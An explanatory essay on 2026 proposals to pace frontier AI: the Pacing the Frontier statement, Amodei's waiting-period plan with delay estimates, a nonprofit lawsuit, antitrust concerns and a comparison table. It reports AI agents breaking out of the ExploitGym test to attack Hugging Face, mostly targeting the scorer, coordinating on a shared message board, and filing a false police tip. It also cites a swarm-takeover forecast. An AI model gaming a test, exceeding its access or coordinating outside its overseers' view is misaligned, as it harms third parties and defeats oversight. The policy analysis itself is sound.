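*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by people who build AI systems, had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July and now has 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not asking anyone to stop or slow down yet. They wanted governments to have that option later.

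The signatories argue that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement doesn't specify what level of capability should trigger a slowdown or who would order one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to make the idea more precise in *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

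The statement mentions no specific incident, though its timing could suggest a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced only a week earlier that its agents were responsible for the attack, and *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, mentioned the two events together. One signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, mentioned ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking when they broke out, but only as evidence that agents can now find and exploit real weaknesses in software.

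A week is also a short time to agree on a text and get more than 1,100 people at competing companies to sign it, so drafting may well have begun before the disclosure. Neither the statement nor these two news stories give a date for the first draft, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show that the attack prompted the statement.

The attack did affect the debate over the statement. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that later findings about the agents' shared message board informed that debate and left many people far more alarmed. Autonomy therefore became more prominent in the discussion than in the statement, which was mainly about the speed of research.

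### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September 2026 for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing role in building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei interprets as the work of a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

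The evidence doesn't fully support that description. Nearly all the attackers whose reasoning the outside investigators classified were targeting the scorer, so their target was connected to passing the test. The argument doesn't depend on the description, though, because agents that will break into other companies' systems for a test score could do serious damage if they were more capable. The 6-to-12-month estimate is a separate forecast, which the incident can't confirm.

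The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Training would continue throughout, because Amodei's idea of pacing does not include halting it.

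The White House chose a looser arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In November, Amodei insisted that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, but he outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Evaluators would work inside every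 frontier company. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate progress across the industry.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. A rise in general capability would trigger the wait, but the danger it addresses comes partly from autonomy. Amodei's worst case is a model that builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which it could do without having goals of its own.

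Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, it has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay, which let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

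### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the November proposals fall far short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models will appear before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days then add up to 84 days.

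Applied to the longer waits, the same assumptions are kinder to Amodei. Six waits of 60 days make 360 days, and six of 90 days make 540, or about a year and a half. But progress won't stop during a wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. A simple formula includes this:

delay = n × w × (1 − s),

where n is the number of generations, w is the length of each wait, and s is the share of normal progress that continues during it. Häggström sets s at zero.

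Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. They found that 60-day waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and 14-day waits by 37 days, because researchers would fall back on an AI model only slightly behind the new one during each wait. If there were six generations of AI models, the 126-day delay would mean that about 65% of normal progress continued during each wait. At that rate, each wait would have to last nearly six months to delay ASI by a year.

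These figures depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will speed up research, which could be badly wrong. Still, the basic objection seems right. A wait that applies only to the newest model can't gain much time if the previous one is almost as useful.

A wait could still be worthwhile if evaluators use it to find problems before the new model starts changing its successors. Fourteen days is very short for this, because METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon. That doesn't include investigating how the model behaves or fixing any problems. A wait of 60 or 90 days would leave time for both.

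Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA), and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it in reply. The company's lead limits the direct effect of stopping. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops for good, its closest rival reaches the same point about three months later. Most of the case for stopping alone therefore has to rest on raising awareness, through the chance that a dramatic sacrifice would persuade other companies or governments to act.

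### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, seeking a much broader halt. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story. Such an order would not depend on a capability threshold or a date. The court would enforce it and decide when to lift it.

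The case relies on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful: letting AI recursively improve itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on any of these claims.

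The evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) centers on autonomy. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack, then lists other incidents in which agents acted "without human control", including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The phrase is accurate in the sense that nobody approved those actions. But Anthropic had assigned the model behind the tip to invent its own tasks, so that incident is good evidence of careless deployment rather than of a system setting its own goal.

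The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements may help show that the companies knew about the dangers, but they don't measure the risk from autonomous agents. The complaint notes that Amodei's fears include a large-scale biological attack, which people could carry out with AI's help.

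Florida's attorney general made a narrower request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. This is the nearest thing to a real pause at a leading developer, and it followed legal action against one company, although OpenAI controls when the pause ends.

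### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection to a pause is that somebody else would continue. President Trump wants rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, as ABC News reports, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Within the United States, OpenAI's pause did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Fable 5.2 in November. (Anthropic did put off training its next model, though, which is some evidence that companies under pressure don't always use a rival's pause to race ahead.)

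Legislation could deal with domestic rivals. Amodei argues that only a universal requirement will work, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. Stanton reports that Amodei would deal with China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, preventing Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets.

How much delay this permits depends on the size of the lead. If American developers are six months ahead and the controls keep the gap from otherwise shrinking, they could wait 60 days, which Gould and Bostock calculate would delay them by four months, and still be two months ahead. They could not accept a delay of a year or two without China's agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, though less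 so about domestic regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. That change has already begun among the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits.

Compliance is also hard to verify, though the difficulty depends on the limit. A very large training run needs a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Violating a waiting period leaves much less evidence, because the model already exists and the company may be running it legitimately for safety tests. Someone would have to check the company's records to see whether researchers were also using it to design the next model. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, much as some banks have government supervisors working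 alongside their staff. That could work where governments can require access. It would be far harder to arrange in another country's secret laboratory, and a country that can't check its rival's compliance has a reason to continue its own research.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would make sick people wait longer for those cures. The 2023 letter and the proposed waiting periods would not affect existing products, so people would lose only the benefits of better models, though those could be large.

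The trade-off depends on how much safety the delay buys. Suppose a permanent catastrophe would destroy N years of AI's benefits, and a delay of d years reduces its probability by Δp. If every year's benefits have the same value, the delay is worthwhile when

Δp × N > d.

If N is 100, a one-year delay has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only people alive today might set N at 40, and would require a reduction of more than 2.5 points. The formula counts only AI's benefits as lost in a catastrophe, so it is biased against delay. But a delay that nobody uses to improve safety would fail the test for any N, so Amodei's question about what to do with the time is a good one.

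Some people also think faster progress is safer. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that rapid work now makes later progress smoother, which may matter more than having extra time. During a pause in training, chips and algorithms could keep improving. If the computing power available to developers triples each year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, and developers could use all of it at once when the pause ended. This possible jump is a good reason to limit computing power as well as training, or to end a pause gradually. The concern applies less to Amodei's waiting period, during which training continues.

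### Incumbents and competition law

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). People who want regulation have similar suspicions. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

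Regulatory capture is a greater concern for some parts of the plan than for others. Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators could cost a new company nearly as much as an established one, so they would favour companies that can easily afford them. Exempting companies below a certain level of capability would reduce that advantage. A waiting period for the most capable models would instead hold back the leaders while smaller rivals catch up. An independent regulator could keep the leading companies from choosing the details of the rules.

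Sacks instead wants worried companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, not government approval, to keep developers careful. Liability works when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but a company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. Because a company can't pay more than it owns, liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

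Competition law can make it illegal for rival companies to agree to hold back their products, even if their motive is safety, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

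The legal risk is greatest when companies voluntarily coordinate a pause, because a company that waits 14 days on its own initiative has made no agreement with anyone, and one that waits because the law requires it is obeying the law. Voluntary coordination is also what companies are most likely to try while Congress does nothing. Congress may begin to act in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, so supporters would need enough votes to override the veto.

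### The calls side by side

The last column of the table separates calls that object to autonomous systems as such from those that mainly object to greater capability.

| Call | What triggers it | What would stop | Who would enforce it | When it would end | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | That training | Developers, or governments if they failed to act | After at least six months | Small |
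| Aguirre, 2025 | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system; computing caps | Building such systems; training or running AI above the caps | Governments, with help from liability law | When countries agree to raise the caps | Central to the argument, but the caps measure computing power |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | That development | Not specified | With scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None in the definition |
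| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not specified; the concern is automated AI research | Nothing yet | Governments, through an international effort | Not applicable | Moderate: AI doing research with less human direction |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Nothing completely; progress would slow | Evaluators, companies and governments | No date | Large, alongside general capability |
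| Amodei, November 2026 | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | Using that model to improve future models | A government agency | After perhaps 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends the wait | Large: the aim is to prevent self-improvement without people |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 2026 | Practices the plaintiffs call unlawful | Development and deployment of new models by five companies | A California court | When the court lifts its order | Large in the evidence, but the halt would cover other models too |
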